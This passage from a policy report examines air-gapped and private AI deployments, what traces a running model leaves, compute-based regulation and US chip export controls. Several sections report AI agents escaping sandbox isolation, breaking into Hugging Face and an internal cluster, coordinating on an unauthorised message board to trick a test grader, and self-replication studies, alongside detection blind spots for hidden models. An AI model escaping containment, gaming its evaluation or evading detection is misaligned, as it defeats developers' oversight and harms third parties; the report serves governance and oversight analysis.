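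The evidence for banks and hospitals is mostly sales material. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) suggests uses such as fraud detection and the analysis of medical images, but names no bank or hospital that has adopted the product. Dave Driggers, chief executive of the cloud company Cirrascale, which sells Gemini on a single server, told VentureBeat in April 2026 that major banks would "finally do stuff like this" by the end of the year (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). His comment suggests that few had done so by April.

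### How the model gets in and stays locked

According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, an installation begins when Google checks the site's space, power and cooling. A hardware company then delivers the servers already mounted in racks. Because the isolated machines cannot download anything, someone downloads the software on a connected computer and carries it in on a portable drive. To confirm that the files arrived intact, the staff compute a checksum, a short number derived from every byte of the files, and check that it matches the one Google supplies.

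An open-weight model can arrive the same way. K3's 1.56 TB of files fit on a 2 TB portable drive, and copying them to a drive that writes 1 GB per second would take 26 minutes. After that, the owner can read, alter and copy the weights freely.

Google and Cirrascale do not give their customers that freedom. Their server uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields a running program and its data from the machine's owner. Driggers says Gemini's weights stay in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the protection, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to return the machine to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. An air-gapped server would presumably also need an encrypted copy of the model on its drives to restart after a power cut.

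Updates are slower than in the cloud. Driggers says the customer can briefly connect the server to Google over a private line, or Cirrascale can erase it and deliver another server with the new model. Scientific American reports that any replacement for Claude must pass security reviews before it reaches a classified government system, and quotes a researcher who says that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". An isolated model will therefore often be older than the one the same developer offers online.

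The air-gapped service may also handle less text at once. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* lists a maximum text length of 32,000 tokens for it, compared with a million for K3. A customer who needs to analyse very long documents in isolation might do better with the open model.

### What the developer can still see

Google also sells an on-site version of Gemini that stays connected, which gives Google far more control. The customer must submit the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician must install the software on site. The server then has to stay online so Google can keep checking that it is running approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection is restored. The customer's data stays on the local network, but Google knows which machine is running and can tell when it goes offline.

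With the air-gapped version, Google has a record of the sale and the site survey but no live connection. Google Cloud's *Protect sensitive data with GDC Air-Gapped* describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The customer's administrators provide the oversight that a cloud provider normally would. Google's on-site software can log every request, and Cirrascale's lets administrators set priorities and token allowances for different users. But Driggers says his server deletes each session's text by default. Unless the customer chooses to save that text, a later investigator might learn little about what people had asked the model to do.

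A cloud provider that charges by the token has to count tokens, so its invoices roughly show how much each customer uses. Dell advertises Gemini at a flat price per server, "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". A customer on those terms pays the same however much it uses the server, so the invoices don't show usage.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe different levels of visibility into their classified deployments. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no technical means of shutting it down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the company also denied being able to manipulate the model there. These statements helped Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk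 and accused it of interfering in military operations, but they also fit how a disconnected system works.

OpenAI says it has kept a role inside the classified network. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software and updates the classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. The company says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. OpenAI refuses to put its models on edge devices, partly because they might end up in autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will stay involved.

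A developer can keep some oversight of a model on servers cut off from the internet if the developer's own staff and software are there.

| Installation | Developer's link after installation | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected version | Constant | Google or the customer |
| Gemini, air-gapped version | None, except for updates | The customer |
| Claude on Pentagon networks | None, according to Anthropic | The Pentagon |
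| OpenAI models on Pentagon networks | Safety software and cleared staff, according to OpenAI | The Pentagon, and probably OpenAI |
| Open-weight model on a private server | None | The owner |

A developer with no connection to the servers has to rely on its contract and on tests made beforehand. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic pointed out in its court filing that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Testing can show how a model behaves, but not what people will later use it for. A developer without access would learn of a breach only if someone inside reported it. Ending the contract wouldn't switch the model off. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon has to remove Claude separately from each system it is built into.

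### One server can hold a near-frontier model

Google's connected Gemini service requires a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each and 1.13 TB in total. That is enough for Unsloth's 861 GB version of K3, but not for K3 at its original precision. The original fits on eight of the newer B300 chips, which is vLLM's minimum for K3. ITPro's *Dell Technologies unveils massive expansion to Dell AI Factory with Nvidia* (2026) gives 252 GB for one chip of this generation in a workstation, so eight hold about 2 TB.

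| Hardware | Memory on the AI chips | Maximum power | Largest version of K3 that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H200 chips | 1.13 TB | about 10 kW | 861 GB |
| Server with 8 B300 chips | about 2 TB | about 14 kW | 1,560 GB (original precision) |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips | about 18 TB | about 130 kW | 11 copies at original precision |

After loading K3, the B300 server has about 450 GB left. Caches for a hundred users, each with a 100,000-token text, would take up 270 GB of that if the software stores each text only once. At the speeds vLLM measured on eight chips, one such server could serve a small organisation. Four Mac Studios could serve one person willing to wait for slow responses.

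Servers with eight B200 chips, the generation before the B300, cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and the memory shortage has probably raised prices since. A server drawing 14 kW around the clock uses about 123,000 kWh a year, which adds only about $18,000 at 15 cents per kWh. Many older server rooms supply only 5 to 10 kW to each rack, so the owner might have to upgrade the wiring and cooling. But 14 kW is not much more than a fast home charger for an electric car draws, and the server takes up only part of one rack.

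The 72-chip rack requires liquid cooling, so it needs a very different room. Dell lists up to 40 TB of fast memory for it, including the memory attached to its ordinary processors. An organisation would need a machine like this to serve thousands of people or to run a model several times larger than K3.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, so it is hard to tell which ones would fit on a single server. Google's connected service runs Gemini 2.5 Flash on one H200 server, so that model must take up less than 1.13 TB. Driggers says his single server runs "full blown Gemini", but Sambi's announcement on the same day specified Flash models, so the interview isn't proof that Google's largest model also fits.

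### Known to the state, or known to nobody?

Isolation keeps outsiders from using or watching a model, but it doesn't keep the model's existence secret. Los Alamos announced in a press release that it had installed one. The Pentagon's use of Claude led to a public lawsuit. Google can identify the buyers of its air-gapped systems, and a court could order it to hand over the list. In each case the state either runs the model itself or could find out who does.

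Other states know less. A foreign government can read that o3 runs on Venado, but it cannot see what the laboratories use it for or whether they have since installed something stronger. A country that made no announcement could run a similar system with its own officials' full knowledge but without other governments knowing.

Private installations of open-weight models come closer to going unnoticed. *Safe at Home* (Binnie, 2026), a magazine project, shows readers how to build an air-gapped AI system with Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. The same approach works with larger models on larger machines. The organisations that have done this can't be counted from public records, which are mostly sales announcements, government statements and court filings. A company that runs Kimi K2.6 on its own eight-chip server may leave little more than an invoice and a download record.

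## What signs does a running model leave, and who could see them?

Invoices and download records date from before the model runs. Once it is running, the model uses electricity, gives off heat, takes up memory and disk space, may exchange data with other machines, and writes text that someone acts on. Different people hold each kind of evidence, and much of it is noticeable only when the amounts are far larger than one copy needs.

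### Buying the hardware

Chip makers and distributors keep records of who bought data-centre chips from them, and customs offices keep records of which shipments crossed a border. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that inspectors check samples of the sales records going back several years. It argues that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

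*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how much of this tracing can be done with public data. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If each of those had 80 GB of memory, 24 could hold one copy of Kimi K3 at its original precision, and a million could hold about 40,000 copies.

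A shop that sells a Mac Studio or a gaming card also has a payment record, but the buyer may only want to edit video. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. The record of a sale remains after the machine is disconnected, so for isolated hardware it is often the best evidence an outsider has.

### Moving the weights

Downloading K3 (1.56 TB) takes about 3.5 hours at 1 Gbit/s, or 35 hours at 100 Mbit/s. A typical American household uses roughly 650 GB a month, so its internet provider could notice a download equal to more than two months of traffic. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model is about 15 GB, smaller than many video games, and downloads in two minutes at 1 Gbit/s. The hosting site's operator has better evidence than the internet provider because they can see which file was requested.

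Transferring a closed model without authorisation would be theft, and the developer is in the best position to see it. Customers receive only text, so a terabyte leaving the servers that hold the weights should look abnormal. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At a limit of 10 Mbit/s, for example, a file as large as K3 would take two weeks to leave, which gives the security team time to react. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company was testing in July 2026 got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring afterwards, and its technical report describes several new controls, including one that detects unusual volumes of outgoing data.

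For an isolated machine, the only record of the transfer may be the site's own log of who brought a drive in.

### Electricity and heat

An American home draws about 1.2 kW on average over a year. Scher and colleagues compare that to the 700 W of a single H100 chip, which is too low. The table compares a home's draw with that of the machines described earlier and of larger clusters. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site.

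| Installation | Power | Equivalent in average American homes | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Mac Studio | 0.3 kW | a quarter | No |
| Four Mac Studios | 1.2 kW | 1 | No |
| Server with 8 B300 chips | 14 kW | 12 | No |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips | 130 kW | 110 | No |
| 1,000 H100 chips | 1 MW | 830 | Unreliably |
| 10,000 H100 chips | 10 MW | 8,300 | Usually |
| 100,000 H100 chips | 100–130 MW | 80,000–110,000 | Yes |

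If an office uses 15 kWh per square foot a year, the 72-chip rack draws as much power as a 75,000-square-foot office, and the eight-chip server draws as much as one of about 8,000 square feet. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and satellite image analysts look for the equipment that removes it. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits entirely in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

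Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW threshold with a test of an image classifier by another researcher, Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to set a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Still, a server that can run K3 at its original precision draws about a seven-hundredth of the power at which the method becomes reliable.

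Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden data centres. This method faces the same problem of scale, since the eight-chip server gives off less heat than a typical home furnace at full power, and a Mac Studio gives off about as much as three seated people.

Electricity companies have more detailed evidence than satellites because they meter each customer. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check one by one. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and a load of that size is also common among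 the millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

Disconnecting a machine from the internet doesn't change its power use, but the utility has no record of that use if the site generates its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power even a large secret site this way. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can't rule out undeclared, actively hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

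People can sometimes reveal a running model that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even for fairly small clusters. But a small site has fewer employees who might come forward, and a private owner with one server may have none.

### Network traffic

Someone using a model on their own machine needs no network connection. If other people connect to it remotely, they exchange very little data with it. A token takes up about four bytes, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second sends around 3 kbit/s before formatting and encryption, much less than a phone call. A million tokens come to about 4 MB, the size of a photograph. An internet provider would struggle to recognise a model from the amount of data, and encryption normally hides the content. A model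 split across several sites creates steadier traffic, because the machines exchange data for every token.

Agents leave more traces than chatbots because they open websites, log in to services and run programs. Websites and services can record an agent's visits, but an agent on isolated hardware can't reach them and so leaves no such records.

### Records on the machine

The clearest evidence is on the machine. It has a weights file of perhaps 15 GB to 1.56 TB, a program that can run it and, while the model is loaded, a process that uses about as much memory as the size of the file. An administrator can see this process in a list of running programs. An isolated machine still has this evidence, but nobody can check it remotely, whether through a company's device-management software or the location checks that some people have proposed for chips.

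A willing owner sees all of this and has no reason to report it. Outsiders then need the owner's cooperation, an informant or a legal right to inspect the machine. If the owner doesn't know the model is there, it is taking resources from the person best able to notice.

A running model takes up memory that other programs may need. A 15 GB model on a 16 GB laptop leaves almost nothing for other programs, which slow down or crash. K3 would take up more than two-thirds of the chip memory on an eight-chip B300 server, even between requests. Unloading it would free the memory, but loading it again from a drive that reads 7 GB per second would take almost four minutes. Software that secretly mines cryptocurrency usually needs much less memory than these models.

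Sustained load is the other sign. A model generating text competes with the owner's programs for memory bandwidth, and the fans speed up. An RTX 5090 running at full power for a month uses about 410 kWh, which would raise an average American home's consumption by almost half. On rented hardware, the load appears on the bill, where eight chips would cost $960 a day at an assumed $5 per chip per hour.

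A small model that runs occasionally on a powerful machine is much less noticeable, and so is one more model at a company that already runs hundreds. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its systems for every copy of the internal model family involved. By July 23, staff had reported that all of the family's workloads were shut down. OpenAI later found another version that was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI owned the machines and was looking for these models, but it still took almost another week to find the last one.

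### Effects of the output

The people a model affects may notice it before its operator does. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on July 19 and identified its own agents as the attackers a day later. The clues included stolen credentials that both companies had found and the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence.

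How noticeable a model's effects are depends much more on what it does than on its size. Investigators will pursue a single agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems, but not a thousand that summarise contracts. Even a conspicuous effect may not reveal where the model runs, since investigators may be able to trace it only to a rented server or a stolen account. An isolated model can affect the outside world only through people who carry its output out, and a report or a piece of code seldom shows which machine produced it.

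### Can a model install and maintain itself?

If an owner doesn't know that a model is on their machine, someone or something else must have put it there. Researchers have tested whether a model could put itself there.

*RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the weights, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping it running. Researchers ran its 86 tasks, sorted into 20 groups, in controlled environments with stand-ins for some real services. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine when the researchers counted just the hardest version of each task. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems,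 but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These rates are for separate tasks, so they overstate how often a model would complete the whole job. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four parts, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

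Researchers at Fudan University tested the last steps together. They gave open-weight models tools and access to their own files, and counted a trial as a success if a second, working copy was running at the end. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5 72B in nine. In a larger 2025 study, 11 of 32 systems succeeded. These models were copying unprotected files on a machine they were already allowed to use, so the tests show skill at installing software, but not that a model could steal guarded weights or take over someone else's computer.

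All of these results are at least a year old, and models have improved greatly since. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took control of well-defended machines at another company, which is much harder than most of what *RepliBench* requires. But a copy of a K3-sized model would need a machine like an eight-chip server to run at a useful speed, and the owners of these expensive machines have good reason to monitor them. A smaller model could run on many more machines, but would be less able to take them over and stay on them.

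### Did weights leave OpenAI's servers in 2026?

There is no public evidence that model weights left OpenAI's systems during the Hugging Face incident. In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI describes agents that reached other companies' systems from inside its own, but does not report that any weights left.

An agent is a model connected to tools. The model ran on OpenAI's chips, and separate virtual computers, called sandboxes, carried out the commands it wrote. The agents got around the limits on what the sandboxes could reach and could then run commands on Hugging Face's servers while the model stayed on OpenAI's chips.

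METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how an automated program would score their test so that they could trick it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after many of the agents' runs at OpenAI had ended, but any copies running elsewhere could have carried on.

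However, METR did not examine how far the security breach went or the events of July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own investigation to learn whether any weights got out. The security company CrowdStrike helped check that investigation. OpenAI has since moved the saved versions of the main model to restricted storage and begun changing their encryption keys.

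More disclosures followed. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's review found other agents had breached their containment in internal tests, and that Anthropic reported similar breaches. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a further batch in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases, disclosed in October, that involved financial, medical and government data. There is no public evidence that weights left in these cases either.

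Delays in discovering and disclosing incidents make this absence of evidence less reassuring. OpenAI rated two of the cases it disclosed in October as critical, but according to Forlini it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue based mostly on public reports, cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. In the Hugging Face case, agents first gained unauthorised internet access on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. OpenAI began to contain the attack on July 20, 55 days later. By comparison, copying out a file the size of K3 over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection could take an afternoon.

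## What does compute accounting count, and what does it miss?

Most laws that regulate AI by computing power count the arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the company that puts the model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, still has this figure. The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

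California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian act in a database of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to do so. Someone who makes small adjustments to an open-weight model at home therefore does not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that New York does not count companies that only use or host other developers' models.

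| Rule | Trigger | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | The model's provider | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 training operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second | The developer or the cluster's owner | Revoked in January 2025 |
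| US rule on cloud customers | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | The cloud provider | Proposed in January 2024, not final a year later |

Running a finished model on one's own machine triggers none of these duties. The EU Act has separate rules for organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, but those apply regardless of computing power.

The state laws do cover some models that outsiders can't see. In both states, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The laws are much weaker on theft. Unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another clause requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its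 developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Why running a model barely registers

If regulators counted inference as well, four M5 Ultra Mac Studios running Kimi K3 would need more than 600,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The model requires about 208 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. Generating 23 tokens a second without a break, the four machines would perform about 1.5 × 10^20 operations in a year.

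Computation at run time can still make up for some training. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If the effect is anywhere near that large, a model well below every legal training-compute threshold could perform like one above it if its owner supplied the extra computation when running it.

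Cloud rules would cover only people who rent their computers. A know-your-customer rule, for example, would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari notes that such rules suit training better than inference, because training customers are few, large and identifiable, while inference consists of a large number of small requests, many sent by programs.

### Twenty mechanisms for a platform that cooperates

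Ansari uses a four-point scale to rate how ready his twenty mechanisms for governing inference are:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
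| Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | 1 |

The first group includes counting each customer's tokens, limiting how fast customers can send requests, filtering outputs and suspending accounts. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed on five.

These ratings show only whether the technology exists. Ansari also assesses whether each mechanism would stop someone determined to get around it, separately for four kinds of adversary (the developer, the organisation deploying the model, its users, and people who modify it), each at three levels of resources. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself; three offer partial protection against it and seventeen are inadequate, mostly because the state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platforms where the mechanisms operate.

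A private owner with a gaming PC is also outside those platforms, and Ansari does not rate his mechanisms for consumer hardware. His seven enforcement mechanisms are all adequate against a deployer with few resources, but that result assumes the deployer uses a commercial service. If an owner downloads K3 and runs it offline, no service can count the tokens or suspend an account.

For such cases, Ansari falls back on controlling the hardware. But his companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that most hardware mechanisms were designed for training and that there is not yet a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

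### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses

H100-equivalents = 16-bit operations per second ÷ 990 trillion

It also expresses the same standard as a total processing performance of 15,840, which is 990 (the number of operations in trillions) times 16 (the number of bits). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* instead compares chips by their peak speed at 8 bits. Neither method counts memory.

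The table converts several machines into H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth. One H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads 3.35 TB per second. The Mac figure is estimated from Apple's comparison with its previous chip. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, gives the specifications of AMD's MI325X.

| Machine | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
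| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 512 GB | 0.11 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Four of these Mac Studios | 0.45 | 26 | 1.4 |
| Server with 8 Nvidia H200 chips | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Server with 8 AMD MI325X chips | 10.5 | 26 | 14 |
| Server with 8 Nvidia B300 chips | 18 | 29 | 19 |

The gaming card can do almost four times as much arithmetic per second as the Mac Studio, and a single H100 can do more than four Macs together. Yet the four Macs can hold K3 at its original precision, while the H100 can't hold even the 466 GB version. Ranking hardware by arithmetic is reasonable for training, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. It is close to useless for generating one user's text, because memory and bandwidth matter far more there.

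The same problem affects data-centre chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory. Nvidia's H20 has more memory and bandwidth than an H100, and the think tank IFP describes it as optimised for inference, but it counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* leaves out every chip with a total processing performance below 4,000, including the H20 and the chip in the Mac Studio.

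### How much computing power is outside data centres?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. It also finds that five companies owned 71% of the total. The count covers data-centre chips wherever they are, so it should include a server in a ministry's basement, but it leaves out gaming cards and Macs.

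No comparable count of consumer hardware exists, but a rough estimate is possible. Nvidia said in 2024 that more than 100 million PCs had its RTX graphics chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That seems to overstate the PCs' capacity, since a popular mid-range card, the RTX 4060, has about a sixteenth of an H100's arithmetic speed. If the average RTX chip has between a thirtieth and a tenth of an H100's speed, these PCs add up to 3 to 10 million H100-equivalents. That would have been 16% to 45% of the combined total at the end of 2025.

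The PCs' share is probably falling. Data-centre capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, the share would now be about 6% to 22%. Counting phones, consoles and other makers' graphics chips would raise it, perhaps by a lot. But most of this capacity is spread across machines with too little memory for a strong model, so the total is a poor guide to how many people could run one.

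### Would a much lower threshold help?

MIRI's draft treaty would set a far lower limit than any existing law. Countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The revoked US order's cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times higher.

Even so, every machine in the table except the B300 server falls below MIRI's limit. The AMD server has about 2 TB of memory, enough for K3 at its original precision, and enough bandwidth to generate up to 350 tokens a second for one user. One building could hold about 140 Mac Studios without exceeding the limit, and they could run 35 copies of K3. The draft lets owners keep such machines outside monitored facilities as long as they don't combine them into larger clusters or use them for prohibited training.

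Lowering the limit further would not solve this, because no limit on arithmetic speed can separate machines that run K3 from machines that run video games. A limit low enough to cover the four Macs, at 0.45 H100-equivalents, would also cover any PC with two RTX 5090s, and one low enough to cover a single Mac would cover a large share of gaming PCs.

MIRI's draft counts operations because its purpose is to stop training. It estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which training would need approval. At that rate, they would need two years to reach 10^24, where the draft bans training, and about 190 years to reach 10^26. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore run a frontier model but not train one from scratch in any useful time. The draft protects less well against changes to existing models. It caps these at 10^23 operations, which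 16 H100s could reach in ten weeks.

The draft acknowledges that its measures can't stop people from using weights that are already public, and says that controlling inference would take more invasive ones. It also says the limit will probably need to be lowered over time, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that pace, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below the computing power of a single RTX 5090 in a little over three years. The draft says that monitoring consumer computers is probably infeasible and morally undesirable, which is one reason it also proposes restricting research that reduces the computation needed for training.

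### What thresholds are good for

Lawmakers designed training thresholds to find the developers of new frontier models. A law that makes a developer assess a model before publishing its weights can affect all later copies without anyone having to find them. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to keep up with the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It also acknowledged that those companies' models might one day need further legislation, and the law requires a yearly review of its definitions.

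Developers can also estimate training compute in advance. MIRI would rather limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Regulators can realistically deal with the dozens of models above the threshold, but not with 100 million PCs. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 operations as of 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens more would pass the EU's threshold within months.

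The thresholds are less reliable at catching every strong model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as it reported for K2, the total would be around 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but only a fifth of California's and New York's. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on one gaming card, on the 36 trillion tokens it reported for Qwen3, the total would be about 6 × 10^24, which is below all three thresholds. The EU could still designate such a model for its capabilities, but the two state laws grant no equivalent power.

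## Which chips and model weights do export controls cover?

US export controls rate each chip's computing power separately, and they apply only when someone exports the chip or transfers it once it is abroad. An American company needs no export licence to run Kimi K3 on a server in its own basement. The controls mostly determine which machines people in China and some other countries can buy, although in June 2026 the government also used them against a model.

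### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that may need an export licence. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. The current structure of these entries dates from a rule in the Federal Register (2023), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds. A larger rule took effect on November 19, 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the thresholds.

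BIS uses two measures:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its score as 15,832. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4.

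The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second part, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. The density test stops a designer from escaping the rule by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. A quarter of an H200 would score 3,958, but its density would be 19.4, so it would need a licence for the same destinations as the whole chip. A tenth of one would score 1,583 and fall outside the rule.

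Neither part applies to a chip that scores below 4,800 and is not designed or marketed for data centres. The table applies this test to several chips. The scores for the gaming cards, the robot computer and the H20 are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds, and the score for Apple's chip is estimated from the 0.11 H100-equivalents given earlier.

| Chip | Score | Memory | Bandwidth | Inside 3A090? |
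|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, data centre | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | Yes, but eligible for licence exceptions |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D, gaming, made for China | about 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor, robots | about 4,100 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia H20, data centre, made for China | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | No |
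| Apple M5 Ultra, desktop | about 1,700 | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | No |

The score doesn't fully capture how fast a chip can run a model. To make the RTX 5090D, Nvidia cut the RTX 5090's arithmetic speed by about 29%, just enough to get under 4,800, and at first left the memory unchanged. The RTX 5090D takes longer to read a prompt, but it can write an answer for one user about as fast as the original.

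The Mac is a more extreme case, with more than 30 times as much memory per point of score as the H200. BIS also scores chips one at a time, so joining four exempt ones does not bring them under the entry. An exporter could send the four-Mac cluster that holds K3 at its original precision to a buyer in Beijing without a licence under 3A090, though other rules still bar sales to military users and blacklisted companies. Sending the same buyer a single H200 would require a licence, although that chip cannot hold even the most compressed version of K3.

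### Where the rules do count memory

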